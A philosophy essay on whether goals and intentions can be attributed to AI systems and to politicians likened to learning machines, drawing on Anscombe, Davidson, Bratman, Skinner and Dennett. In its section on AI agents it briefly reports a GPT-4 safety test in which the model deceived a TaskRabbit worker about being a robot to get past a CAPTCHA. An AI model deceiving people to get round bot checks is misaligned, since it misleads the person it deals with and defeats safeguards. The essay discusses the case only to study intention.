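# Whether intentions can be attributed to AI systems and to leaders who seem to decide by trial and error

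## What it means to act on an intention

People usually explain what someone does by saying what the person wanted and why. In 2017 Robert Burton argued in the New York Times that this kind of explanation fails for Donald Trump. In extracts reprinted in *Maybe Trump's behavior is explained by a simple Machine Learning (A.I.) algorithm* (Bownds, 2017), Burton calls Trump a "black-box" president, a rudimentary learning machine with no line of reasoning that anyone could recover by asking why. But a politician who repeats what works may be doing so on purpose. The dispute raises the general question of when to explain behaviour by goals, intentions and reasons, and when a black-box description, which covers only inputs, outputs and past feedback, is enough. The question is even more pressing for AI systems, because learning from feedback really does produce them.

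An intention is a commitment to do something, held for a reason, that guides further planning and action. The reason is the consideration on which the agent acts, as distinct from other causes of the behaviour. Having a goal requires less. A system has a goal if it is organised so that its behaviour tends to bring about a particular state of affairs. An autopilot holding a plane at 10,000 metres has a goal in this sense, though it has made no commitment.

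Suppose a speaker on a book tour tells a joke about airport security, and the audience laughs. She tells it again the next night, and by the end of the month it opens every talk. In some sense, she obviously tells it because they laughed, but several quite different things could make that true.

### Anscombe's question

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished three ways we talk about intention. A speaker may intend to open Friday's talk with a joke, tell it with the intention of warming up the room, and tell it intentionally rather than let it slip. Anscombe held that an action is intentional when we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting.

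Some replies show that the question "Why?" doesn't apply. If someone asks the speaker why she clicks her pen all through the joke, and she didn't know she was clicking it, she wasn't doing it intentionally. Nor does the question apply to a hiccup. Anscombe's harder case is a person who knocks a cup off a table because something startled him. He can say why he did it without evidence, yet the fright is a cause of what he did and not a reason for doing it. She conceded that the line between causes and reasons isn't always sharp, and gave "I put it down because he told me to" as an example. "I told it again because they laughed" looks like another. The laughter may have been a reason to tell the joke again, or it may have been more like the fright, a cause of the speaker's telling it.

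One piece of behaviour also has many true descriptions, and the agent may know only some of them. The speaker is telling a joke, and she is also upsetting an airport guard in the third row. If she has no idea that he is there, she doesn't upset him intentionally. The case is less clear if she knows and doesn't care. Anscombe imagined a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says that he was only doing his job. She held that this reply falls outside the range of answers that mark an intentional action, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry describes him as poisoning the household intentionally without intending to. An argument over whether somebody "meant it" should first settle which description of the behaviour is in question.

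Anscombe allowed "for no particular reason" as a proper answer to her "Why?" question. She compared it to saying "none" when asked how much money is in your pocket, which answers the question rather than rejecting it. In *Actions and questions*, Lilian O'Brien argues that the comparison fails because asking for someone's reason presupposes that there is one, whereas asking how much money someone has doesn't presuppose that there is any. Saying "no reason" therefore corrects the questioner's mistake, much as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects someone who asks why you stole them. She concludes that the "Why?" question doesn't apply to some things people do intentionally, such as idly drumming their fingers on a table. It usually applies, she thinks, because the people we ask normally exercise rational capacities when they act.

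O'Brien seems right about the presupposition. If so, failing to find a "why" behind a decision doesn't show that nobody intended it, which is awkward for Burton. But Anscombe held that if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no intentional action. O'Brien notes that interpreters still dispute her argument. Readiness to give a reason doesn't prove much either, because the reason has to be connected with the act, and a chatbot will supply a fluent reason for nearly anything on request.

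### Davidson on having a reason and acting on it

In his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Donald Davidson proposed that an agent's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude to actions of some kind, such as wanting a haircut, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude and belief explain why the action appealed to the agent, and Davidson claimed that they must also cause the action.

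The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes that he can get both there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose that he went for the haircut. Davidson held that the haircut was the real reason because the wish for it moved him and the wish for soda didn't. Jeff Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes a passage in which Davidson rests his argument on the idea that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and complains that talk of justification remains obscure until somebody accounts for that "because".

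The speaker may be in Larry's position. She wants a stiff room to relax and believes that the joke will relax it, but she also loves the sound of laughter. If asked why she tells the joke, she will mention the stiff room. That could be a good reason to tell it, and one she really has, without being why she tells it.

Philosophers who treat explanation by purpose as basic deny that the "because" is causal. They appeal instead to what would have happened if things had been different. For example, Mary eats asparagus, which is delicious and healthy. If she would have skipped it had it been unhealthy, and eaten it even had it not been delicious, then she ate it for her health. On their view, the truth of that explanation doesn't depend on causal relations between her mental states and her movements. Whichever side is right, it is useful to check an intention this way, for instance by asking whether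 the speaker would drop the joke if the audience were already at ease.

A want and a belief can cause a movement without making it an intentional action, as Davidson himself showed. His climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens, though he never chose to loosen it. One common repair is to require that the want keep guiding the movement while it happens. The climber's movement fails this test because his hands would have opened the same way on a stickier rope. A speaker who slows down when the front row looks lost passes it, because she is adjusting her speech to get her point across. The requirement matters for anything that learns from rewards, because a comedian's taste for laughter could have put a joke into her act over several months without guiding how she tells it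 tonight.

### Bratman on plans

In 1963 Davidson thought that citing the intention behind an act only redescribes the act in terms of the agent's reason, and that there is no separate state of intending. He later gave up this view. It has trouble with cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book, so there is no act yet to redescribe. Most philosophers of action have followed the later Davidson in accepting a state of intending, though some admirers of Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it.

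If intention is a state of its own, it should do something that a strong desire doesn't. Michael Bratman (1987) argued that intentions are parts of plans, usually incomplete ones. People need plans because they can't think everything through afresh at every moment. Bratman then worked with two researchers at SRI International to design an artificial reasoner based on this idea. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) is about any agent, human or robot, that needs time to think while the world keeps changing.

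A speaker who decides on Tuesday to open Friday's talk with a joke stops comparing openings. She still has to work out the means, such as finding a photograph that the joke needs. The decision also rules out conflicting options. When the organiser suggests opening with a string quartet, she declines because it clashes with her plan, without weighing the quartet against the joke. She also tends not to reconsider the decision itself. Bratman and colleagues gave their reasoner an override, a list of conditions under which it reviews a plan anyway. If a plane crashes near the town on Thursday, the speaker should reconsider the joke. An agent whose override is too sensitive reconsiders everything and might as well have no plans, while one whose override is not sensitive enough would tell the joke despite the crash.

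On this account, an observer learns very little from repetition. The evidence is what someone does between deciding and acting, such as hunting for the photograph or refusing the quartet. Changes of course also need careful interpretation, because erratic people can have intentions that don't last. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) discusses Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay and later decides to fight, each choice expresses something he values. Bratman counts him as governing himself at both moments but not over time.

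### Three claims about one joke

The speaker tells the joke for the thirtieth time and explains that she likes to put people at their ease. An observer might make any of these claims about her:

- **The behaviour has a goal.** Her routine tends to produce laughter, and it shifts so as to go on producing it. When a line falls flat, the line changes.
- **She acts on an intention.** She has settled on getting a laugh and tells the joke as a means to that.
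- **Her stated reason is the real one.** What moves her is the wish to put people at their ease.

Laughter could have shaped a comedian's routine without her noticing. She would still be telling a joke intentionally, since she knows she is telling one. The routine would have laughter as its goal, but she would not intend to get a laugh by it. Or she may have planned the routine to get a laugh and tell interviewers a nicer story. In that case she acts on an intention, but her stated reason is false, whether she is lying or mistaken.

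Much confusion comes from treating these claims as the same. Burton denies that there are reasons to recover, but a machine with criteria of success still has something its behaviour tends towards. A politician who gives a false explanation may still have had a reason, since people who lie about their reasons generally have some. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have an intention. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett treats successful prediction as central, while others require the right inner state.

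### Past feedback and present search

Trial-and-error optimisation means trying variations, keeping those that score well on some measure of success and dropping the rest. The speaker might try five jokes in a week, drop the three that get silence and keep the other two. She doesn't need to know why those two work.

How the airport joke got into the comedian's act doesn't settle why she tells it on a given night. She may tell it out of habit, or she may first imagine how this audience would react to it and to the one about her dentist, then pick the one she expects to go better. In the second case she is searching, because she generates options, estimates how each would go and chooses on that basis. Bratman and colleagues described AI planning in much the same way, as a search through possible actions for a sequence that achieves a goal. Burton lists Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, among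 his trial-and-error networks, but it played mainly by searching through the moves ahead.

Suppose a performer always tells a joke that gets a laugh. She may tell it because she expects the laugh, or out of habit because it got laughs before. On an ordinary night, nobody in the audience could tell which. The difference would show if she learned at the last minute that this was a memorial evening and nobody wanted to laugh. If she chooses by looking ahead, she will drop the joke at once. If she drops it only after a few evenings go badly, it was a habit, because past reward produced it and she did not adjust it at once when the laugh lost its value.

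Feedback can also produce a system that searches through possible future moves, which arguments that a system "was only trained to" do something tend to overlook. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found something like a map of the board in its internal activity, and when they flipped a square on the map, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. But there is no evidence that the network uses the map to play out future moves, and a set of learned responses to positions might account for its play. By contrast, the paper cites work by Jenner and colleagues that found signs that a network trained on chess looks several moves ahead. Since training produced both networks, knowing that feedback shaped a system isn't enough to tell whether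 it searches ahead or relies on learned responses.

### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights, that developers train to predict text. The network learns to estimate P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error across a body of text that can run to trillions of words. As Millière and Buckner explain, the resulting model continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on sample prompts with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. In another stage, developers train the most advanced models to write out a "chain of thought"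 before they answer.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model can't be reasoning or planning because it only predicts tokens. This inference ignores the model's later training and mistakes the objective that shaped the model for a complete description of what it does. Natural selection shaped humans through reproduction, but reproducing isn't all that humans do.

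To make an AI agent, developers run a language model in a loop and give it tools and memory. The model's output becomes an action, such as a web search or a computer command, and the result goes back in as input until the task is done. The loop puts time between deciding and acting, which is when plans guide action in Bratman's account. A plan that the model writes down at step three can constrain what it does at step forty, but researchers have to check case by case whether it does.

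An early example comes from a safety test of GPT-4 that OpenAI reported in 2023. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and it had access to TaskRabbit, where people hire freelancers. A freelancer jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, the model wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot", then deceived him in its reply. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this involves a basic form of multi-step planning, although the goal humans supplied wholly determined the "intention". The behaviour plainly had a goal, but whether the model acted on an intention is open to argument. Davidson's problem arises here too, because the transcript can't show whether the line about robots produced the deception or merely came before it.

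Most positions in this debate don't make intention depend on consciousness. Millière and Buckner point out that even if systems built on language models have some limited agency, it doesn't follow that they are conscious. Anscombe's account probably comes closest to requiring consciousness, because she thinks that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. A reader could fairly doubt that anything unconscious knows what it is doing in that way.

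## The black-box view of leaders and machines

During the 2016 campaign, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil proposed that Donald Trump worked like a machine learning algorithm, and other writers have since made similar comparisons. They all object to explaining what Trump says by a hidden strategy, but they compare him to different kinds of machine. O'Neil describes one that learns from its audience, Ian Leslie one that follows a few fixed rules, and Mike Masnick one that generates plausible text.

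### A learner, a rule-follower and a text generator

In *Donald Trump is like a biased machine learning algorithm*, a post on her blog, mathbabe, O'Neil argues that Trump has no principles to guide him but does have a method. At rallies he steers his talk one way or another and watches how the crowd reacts. He repeats the lines people like and never reuses the ones that bore them, though he would much rather agitate people than bore them. Since he learns only from the people who come to his rallies, he ends up with lines that delight them and appal many others.

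The following February, O'Neil extended the model to Trump's White House in her newspaper column *Is Trump equivalent of Skynet?*, where she identified the feedback as coming from close advisers, Fox News and Twitter. She thought this data became outdated quickly, which would explain why Trump changed his policies so often. She also noted that he had voiced mostly Democratic views when he mixed with New Yorkers. The model is appealing because it explains a lot with few assumptions. It also predicts that a different audience would produce different opinions.

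In the New Statesman in 2017, Leslie argued that Trump can't learn and follows a few rules whatever happens: hit back when attacked, heighten any controversy, and create a distraction when the news is bad. He compared Trump to MGonz, a chatbot that the student Mark Humphrys wrote in the late 1980s to answer every remark with abuse. Humphrys once left it connected to his university's network, and an anonymous user argued with it for an hour and a half. MGonz could do this without any memory of the conversation, because an insult only has to respond to the last remark. In Leslie's view, Trump communicates in the same way and draws everyone else into the quarrel.

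Masnick's *The Hallucinating ChatGPT Presidency*, published in Techdirt in April 2025, discusses an interview in which Trump told Time that Joe Biden wouldn't have done such an interview. When the journalist replied that Biden had done one, Trump said that he had read Biden's interview and that Biden had done badly. Masnick thinks Trump answers as a chatbot does, by combining the question with standing instructions such as "accept no blame" and producing confident words that roughly fit.

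Masnick also ran an experiment in which he told Gemma 2, an open Google model, to play a narcissistic president of the largest country on earth who never accepts responsibility, and gave it Time's questions. Its answers included attacks on the press, boasts, and a promise to "make America great again". As one of Masnick's readers objected, the model may simply have been imitating Trump. The experiment shows that a language model can produce answers like Trump's, but this is only weak evidence that Trump produces his answers the way a language model does.

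These models make different predictions. If one of Trump's favourite lines met silence for a week, O'Neil's learner would drop it, while Leslie's rule-follower would keep using it. A learner must retain some trace of what worked, whereas Leslie describes a man who retains nothing. Leslie also compares Trump to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist abuse from Twitter users within hours, which is confusing because Tay did learn. The output of Masnick's text generator depends on the question and the standing instructions. Someone could combine the models, perhaps as a learner that has settled into fixed rules, but evidence for one can easily be evidence against another. For instance, if Trump has held the same views on trade for decades, that counts against O'Neil's model but not Leslie's.

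Another, more ordinary explanation is that the behaviour is a familiar political or sales tactic. One of O'Neil's readers remarked that her description would to some degree fit any politician who had ever changed position for political advantage. One of Masnick's readers recognised a technique from sales training, generally used on purpose, in which the seller picks a few points and brings every question back to them.

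### From the puzzle box to the rally

Psychologists had something like O'Neil's model more than a century earlier. Edward Thorndike shut a cat in a box, where it struggled until it happened to move the latch. As he kept putting it back, it gradually stopped making the movements that hadn't worked and got out faster. The law of effect, which generalises from results like this, is roughly that animals repeat actions that are followed by a reward.

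B. F. Skinner turned this idea into a general alternative to explaining behaviour by purposes. *Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981) compares learning from reward with natural selection. A species has eyes because ancestors that saw better were more likely to pass the trait on, not in order to see better. Skinner thought the same holds for what an individual learns to do, and wrote that "only past consequences figure in selection." If he is right, a leader uses a line at a rally because earlier crowds applauded it, not in order to win applause that night.

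Skinner's view is stricter than O'Neil's. He denies that this kind of learning is trial and error in *A Brief Survey of Operant Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), a short summary of his work. A hungry rat touches a lever, a food dispenser operates, and the rat begins pressing the lever rapidly. The rat wasn't trying to do anything when it first touched the lever, so it had no errors to learn from. Trump, as O'Neil describes him, experiments on his crowds and watches the results, which sounds much more purposeful than what the rat does.

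Skinner also notes that a response must first occur for other reasons before anything can reinforce it. Selection can explain why a line stays in the speech, but not how it got there. One of O'Neil's readers raised this problem using the example of Trump's remarks about the Khans, the parents of a soldier who died in Iraq. As far as the reader knew, Trump hadn't tried them out at a rally first. O'Neil agreed that Twitter was a second source of data. That helps her model, but it still explains little about where new material comes from.

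Skinner thought that people become aware of their own behaviour because others ask them questions like "Why did you do that?" On this view, an answer to Anscombe's question is itself behaviour that a community has encouraged, and it may have little to do with what caused the act.

### Can a language model mean what it produces?

Skinner allowed that selection by consequences also happens in machines that living things make. But a recent argument against attributing intentions to language models is based on meaning rather than reward. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, claim that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

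Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman named Sita who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they will naturally think she is talking about that. Yet what she said seems to be false. If so, her own intention settles what "bat" meant, even though no listener could have guessed it. They extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds or letters could have had countless meanings. They don't think speakers must consciously choose one. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she spoke.

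They give several reasons why a language model can't have even this modest kind of intention:

- **Encoding.** Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the system converts them into lists of numbers. "Bat" gets the same numbers whether it came from a text about caves or one about cricket.
- **Indifference to subject matter.** The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing tells it that its numbers stand for words.
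- **Training.** Developers train the model to predict tokens from start to finish. If it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

The argument from encoding looks weak to me only at its first step, and that step carries most of the weight.

A token does start with the same numbers every time. But in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, later layers adjust those numbers to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in the two texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that numbers of any kind still allow many interpretations. That seems right, but the firing of Sita's neurons does too, so they still have to explain what her brain has that the network lacks.

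The argument from training is another case of the redescription fallacy. When developers train a model on responses that people have ranked, a response scores well because people prefer it, whether or not it matches the next words of some existing text.

Other philosophers deny that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions in this way. Mandelkern and Linzen describe someone who has read a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano but can still refer to him by name, because she picked the name up from people who used it for him. Language models also got their words from such people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't referring to the emperor, so borrowing a name requires an intention to borrow it. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention must be very slight, and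 that they know of no clear argument that a language model can or can't have it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its texts were the same as in English, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that meaning makes no difference to what the model does. This is a good argument about a model that learns only from text, but it is less persuasive for the many current models that also learn from images, because changing what "bat" refers to would change which pictures go with the word.

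Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why people would find language models so useful even if the models don't mean anything. They compare the output to a sentence-shaped trail that an ant has accidentally left in the sand. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they can learn true things that way.

Even if this is right, it doesn't show that AI systems lack goals. An AI agent could be organised to book a flight whether or not the words it produces mean anything. The argument also doesn't apply to Trump, who surely refers to tariffs when he says "tariffs". Masnick complains that Trump doesn't care whether his answers are true, but people who don't care about the truth can still intend to impress someone.

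### Is there a "why" to recover?

Burton's argument, in the extracts that Bownds reprints, has roughly these steps:

1. Feedback selected the decision, by strengthening what won and pruning what lost.
2. No line of reasoning produced the decision.
3. So there is no "why" to recover, and counterarguments are irrelevant.

In REINS's *Trump explained as a first generation AI-system*, Utrecht University researchers with a project on responsible AI described Burton's piece as "spot on".

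Burton's examples don't support the claim about feedback very well. Deep Blue mainly searched ahead, and the rules by which it scored positions came largely from its engineers rather than from trial and error. Google DeepMind is a better example because its Go program, AlphaGo, learned from recorded games and then from playing against itself, though it also searched ahead before it moved. Neither Burton nor O'Neil tallies which lines Trump tried, how crowds reacted and which lines he kept, so the claim that feedback selected his decisions is plausible but rests on impressions.

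Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that no reasoning was involved, since feedback can produce a system that looks ahead. Burton's own thought experiment describes such a system, a network that works out the best strategy for winning the presidency. It runs simulations, identifies the areas where a personal appearance would be best received, and recommends outrage if outrage is the only way to win. If someone asked why it recommended outrage, a good answer would be that the alternatives lost in the simulations.

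Burton argues that there is no "why" by saying that we might as well ask why Amazon recommends James Ellroy and Elmore Leonard to someone who has just bought *Crime and Punishment*. He is probably right that the software doesn't understand the novels, but the question has an answer: other customers' clicks and purchases linked the books, and Amazon wants to sell more of them. Since the software doesn't act on this as a reason, Burton could still make the weaker claim that it has no reasons of its own. A network may also contain reasoning even if its workings are hard to read, and researchers have started to read some of those workings.

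O'Neil's version still gives Trump a goal. She says that it is to "not be boring", and that he has said as much himself. If he knows that he wants to entertain people and says outrageous things for that purpose, he has an intention in the full sense. She warns readers against thinking that he has a strategy beyond getting attention, then ends her column with the hope that "his strategy is simply ineffective". The Utrecht researchers likewise describe Trump as interested only in winning. These writers may be right to replace a grand goal with a petty one, but this is a disagreement about what Trump wants.

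### Explaining and explaining away

Daniel Dennett had replied to a similar argument decades earlier. He first agrees with Skinner in part in "Skinner Skinned", a 1978 essay that also appears in *Brainstorms* (Dennett 1981). Suppose Tom takes the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes Macy's is uptown. This explanation assumes Tom is rational enough to connect this want and belief, so it can't be psychology's final explanation, because psychology is supposed to explain how people come to be rational. Skinner concluded that psychologists should drop wants and beliefs altogether. Dennett thinks this goes too far, because geneticists made good use of genes long before they knew what genes were.

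Skinner's deeper mistake, according to Dennett, was to confuse explaining intelligence with explaining it away. Sometimes an explanation does show that behaviour was less clever than it looked. The wasp *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and checks the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. Skinner liked to explain pigeons' behaviour in a similar way. When his students watched a pigeon learn to turn in a circle and said that it was hoping for food, he gave them a simpler account.

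Dennett thinks the simplicity of Skinner's account undermined the students' description, and that they would have concluded the pigeon was pretty smart if Skinner had given them hundreds of pages on its complicated inner mechanisms. So a history of reward doesn't by itself show that behaviour is unintelligent. It matters how simple the resulting mechanism is, and how the behaviour changes when circumstances do.

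People generally do better than the wasp. The first time a robber demands your wallet, you hand it over, though nobody has ever rewarded you for doing that. Skinner would have to say that you had some relevantly similar experience before, without knowing what it was or which similarity matters. Dennett compares this to Molière's doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. He says Skinner would be proved right if people were little better than wasps, handing over their wallets only after conditioning and still doing so once the robber had shown them that his gun was empty.

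Another of Dennett's examples resembles Burton's learning machine. Two chess programs play each other all night and adjust how they evaluate positions according to what has worked. Nobody records the games, so in the morning no one can predict the programs' moves from their past rewards. A chess player can still predict the moves fairly well by asking what the best move would be. It is therefore useful to ask what the moves are for, even though the programs improved by trial and error. Dennett doesn't conclude that the programs must really have beliefs.

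In the next essay in the book, Dennett goes further and argues that any adequate psychology will need some version of the law of effect. An explanation of intelligence can't assume intelligence at the start, and selection by consequences is one of the few processes that avoid doing so. If he is right, something like it should lie behind intelligent behaviour as well as stupid behaviour. A follower of Skinner could accept this and still prefer to study behaviour through its consequences, but he couldn't infer from a history of reward that there was no intention.

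Leslie's model holds up better than Burton's here, because a handful of rigid rules is the kind of simple mechanism that would explain intelligence away. This depends on whether the rules are really that rigid. Leslie says that Trump follows them even when they harm him, which would make him look like the wasp. To test this, one would also have to look for occasions when Trump had a good reason not to hit back and refrained, but Leslie doesn't discuss any.

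### Hidden strategies

Leslie complains that whenever Trump damages himself, somebody suggests that he must have a deeper strategy. Masnick similarly wants journalists to stop treating improvised answers as careful strategy. This objection seems to be the best part of the black-box view. If a commentator can adjust the secret plan to fit whatever Trump does next, the plan explains his behavior no better than a "sleep-producing power" explains why opium makes people sleep. To show that Trump had a plan, the commentator would need separate evidence, such as preparations he made beforehand or options he turned down because they conflicted with it.

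But we should be just as suspicious of explanations that rely on hidden histories of feedback. Burton says that Trump has "widely fluctuating criteria of success", and if the criteria can change at any time, almost any decision will count as a success by some standard. We can also reject the idea of a secret plan and still attribute simpler intentions to a leader. A politician may say something outrageous because he wants attention and expects to get it, which is a reason, even if not a very deep one.

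## The intentional stance and how it is applied

Explaining a politician's outburst by his wish for attention means appealing to a desire and a belief. Dennett's theory is about when such explanations work and what makes them true. It starts from the narrower problem of how to predict a chess computer's moves.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or "stances", that someone playing chess against a computer could use to predict its moves. From the physical stance, she would work out the next move from the state of the machine's circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but would take hopelessly long. From the design stance, she would assume that the machine works as designed and follow the program's instructions herself. From the intentional stance, she would work out the best move, given the rules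 and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to play it. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance.

Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but adds a way for the prediction to be wrong. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction assumes that the clock works. If someone pumps it full of liquid helium, only physics will predict what it does. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so it will mislead someone playing against a computer with a blind spot. The same person might switch between stances, taking the intentional stance while playing the computer, the design stance while improving its program and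 the physical stance while repairing it.

Dennett sets out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

The interpreter attributes to an agent the beliefs it ought to have, which are those that are true, relevant to its interests and available from its experience. You could easily learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, but you probably don't know it, because you don't care. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. For instance, someone may believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that Jones told it to him, that Jones is clever and that Jones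 had no wish to deceive him. The interpreter also attributes desires, starting with familiar ones such as survival, food and comfort, then adding desires for whatever the agent takes to be the means to those. The interpreter begins by assuming the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as mistakes turn up.

If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its training. Dennett used cases like this against Skinner. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch farther away, the mouse will presumably take a fifth step. If training had tied a stimulus to a bodily movement, the mouse would instead jab its nose into empty air.

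A follower of Skinner could answer that the mouse learned to produce an effect, the bar going down, rather than a set of movements. Dennett replies with the example of a man who has earned rewards for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If he is shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads distort the apparent length of lines, he will be fooled, because he presses the button under the line he believes is longer. This wouldn't happen if training had tied his response to actual length. A behaviourist might try to define the stimulus by its effect on the eye, but would then have to describe that effect without using "looks longer".

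### Why Dennett calls the patterns real

Suppose that a chess position has 30 legal moves, of which only three are any good. These numbers are illustrative, though Dennett guesses that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position have any merit. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking one move from 30 takes log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits, while picking one from three takes about 1.6. By narrowing the choice to good moves, the intentional stance therefore reduces the uncertainty by log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, per move, and by roughly 133 bits over a game of 40 moves.

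The shortlist saves fewer bits if the computer sometimes plays a move that isn't on it. If p is the share of the computer's moves that are on the shortlist, an observer needs an average of H(p) + p·log₂(3) + (1 − p)·log₂(27) bits per move, where H(p) is the average number of bits needed to record whether a move was on the list.

| Moves on the shortlist | Bits saved per move |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 |
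| 90% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0 |

The saving disappears at 10% because three moves picked at random from 30 would do equally well. So the stance can be wrong fairly often and still be worth using, but it can also fail outright. Some formal measures of goal-directedness use a similar comparison to assess how far pursuing a given goal explains a system's behaviour.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses this idea of compression to explain what patterns are. A pattern in some data is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every piece. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, the "glider", travels diagonally across the grid. The grid contains only cells, but anyone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict with far less work which cells will be on.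 Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in the behaviour of things made of neurons or transistors.

This is why he doesn't regard them as a convenient fiction. The opponent can choose to draw up a shortlist, but she has no control over whether the computer's moves fall on it. Horoscopes, by contrast, aren't known to predict anyone's life reliably. Dennett points out that if they did so for some people, we could call those people "astrological systems".

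The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough physicists could predict everything we do, particle by particle. They would no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have counted as the same order and had the same effect on the market.

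He also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. They listen as Mrs Gardner answers the phone, tells the caller it's fine to bring the boss home for dinner, and asks the caller to buy some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will pull up with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after calculating every near miss on the road, and has no idea how the human did it.

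In 1971 Dennett said only that we can predict certain systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and that it was a mistake to worry about whether a chess computer really has any. In 1981 he went further, saying that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. This is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Critics such as Ned Block, who imagined a machine that looks up all its replies in an enormous table, think that behaviour can't settle whether a system has these states.

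The argument about compression supports the earlier claim more than the later one. It shows that "the computer wants to win" captures something about the moves that doesn't depend on who is watching, but not that wanting consists in nothing more. We also can't learn much from it about how a system works. Dennett predicts that if you asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say 35, and he notes that the success of such a prediction can't confirm any theory of what goes on in their heads. Similarly, accurate predictions from the intentional stance can't establish whether a chess program searches ahead or relies on learned responses.

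### Is the stance too cheap?

An intentional description has to do more than predict behaviour correctly, or almost anything might seem to qualify. Dennett's example is the lectern he is speaking from, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but it saves no bits because everyone already knew that.

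The thermostat is a harder case, because saying "it turns the boiler off when it believes the room is warm enough" does predict something. The prediction carries at most one bit of information, since the boiler is either on or off, and anyone who understands the switch can make it without mentioning beliefs. Dennett nevertheless puts the thermostat at the very bottom of a scale, rather than drawing a line between things that really have beliefs and things we merely treat as if they did.

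In Dennett's view, a system moves up the scale as its connections to the world become richer. Someone could attach the thermostat's mechanism to a water tank or a train, and its "too cold" state would then concern water level or speed, so the thermostat hardly has a belief about heat. Now suppose engineers give it a camera that can recognise shivering people, a microphone so that people can complain to it, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. They also have it choose and buy the fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else without rebuilding it, and harder to interpret its states as being about anything except the temperature of this room. This partly answers the complaint that Dennett ignores what is inside a system, since nothing with a simple interior could do all of this.

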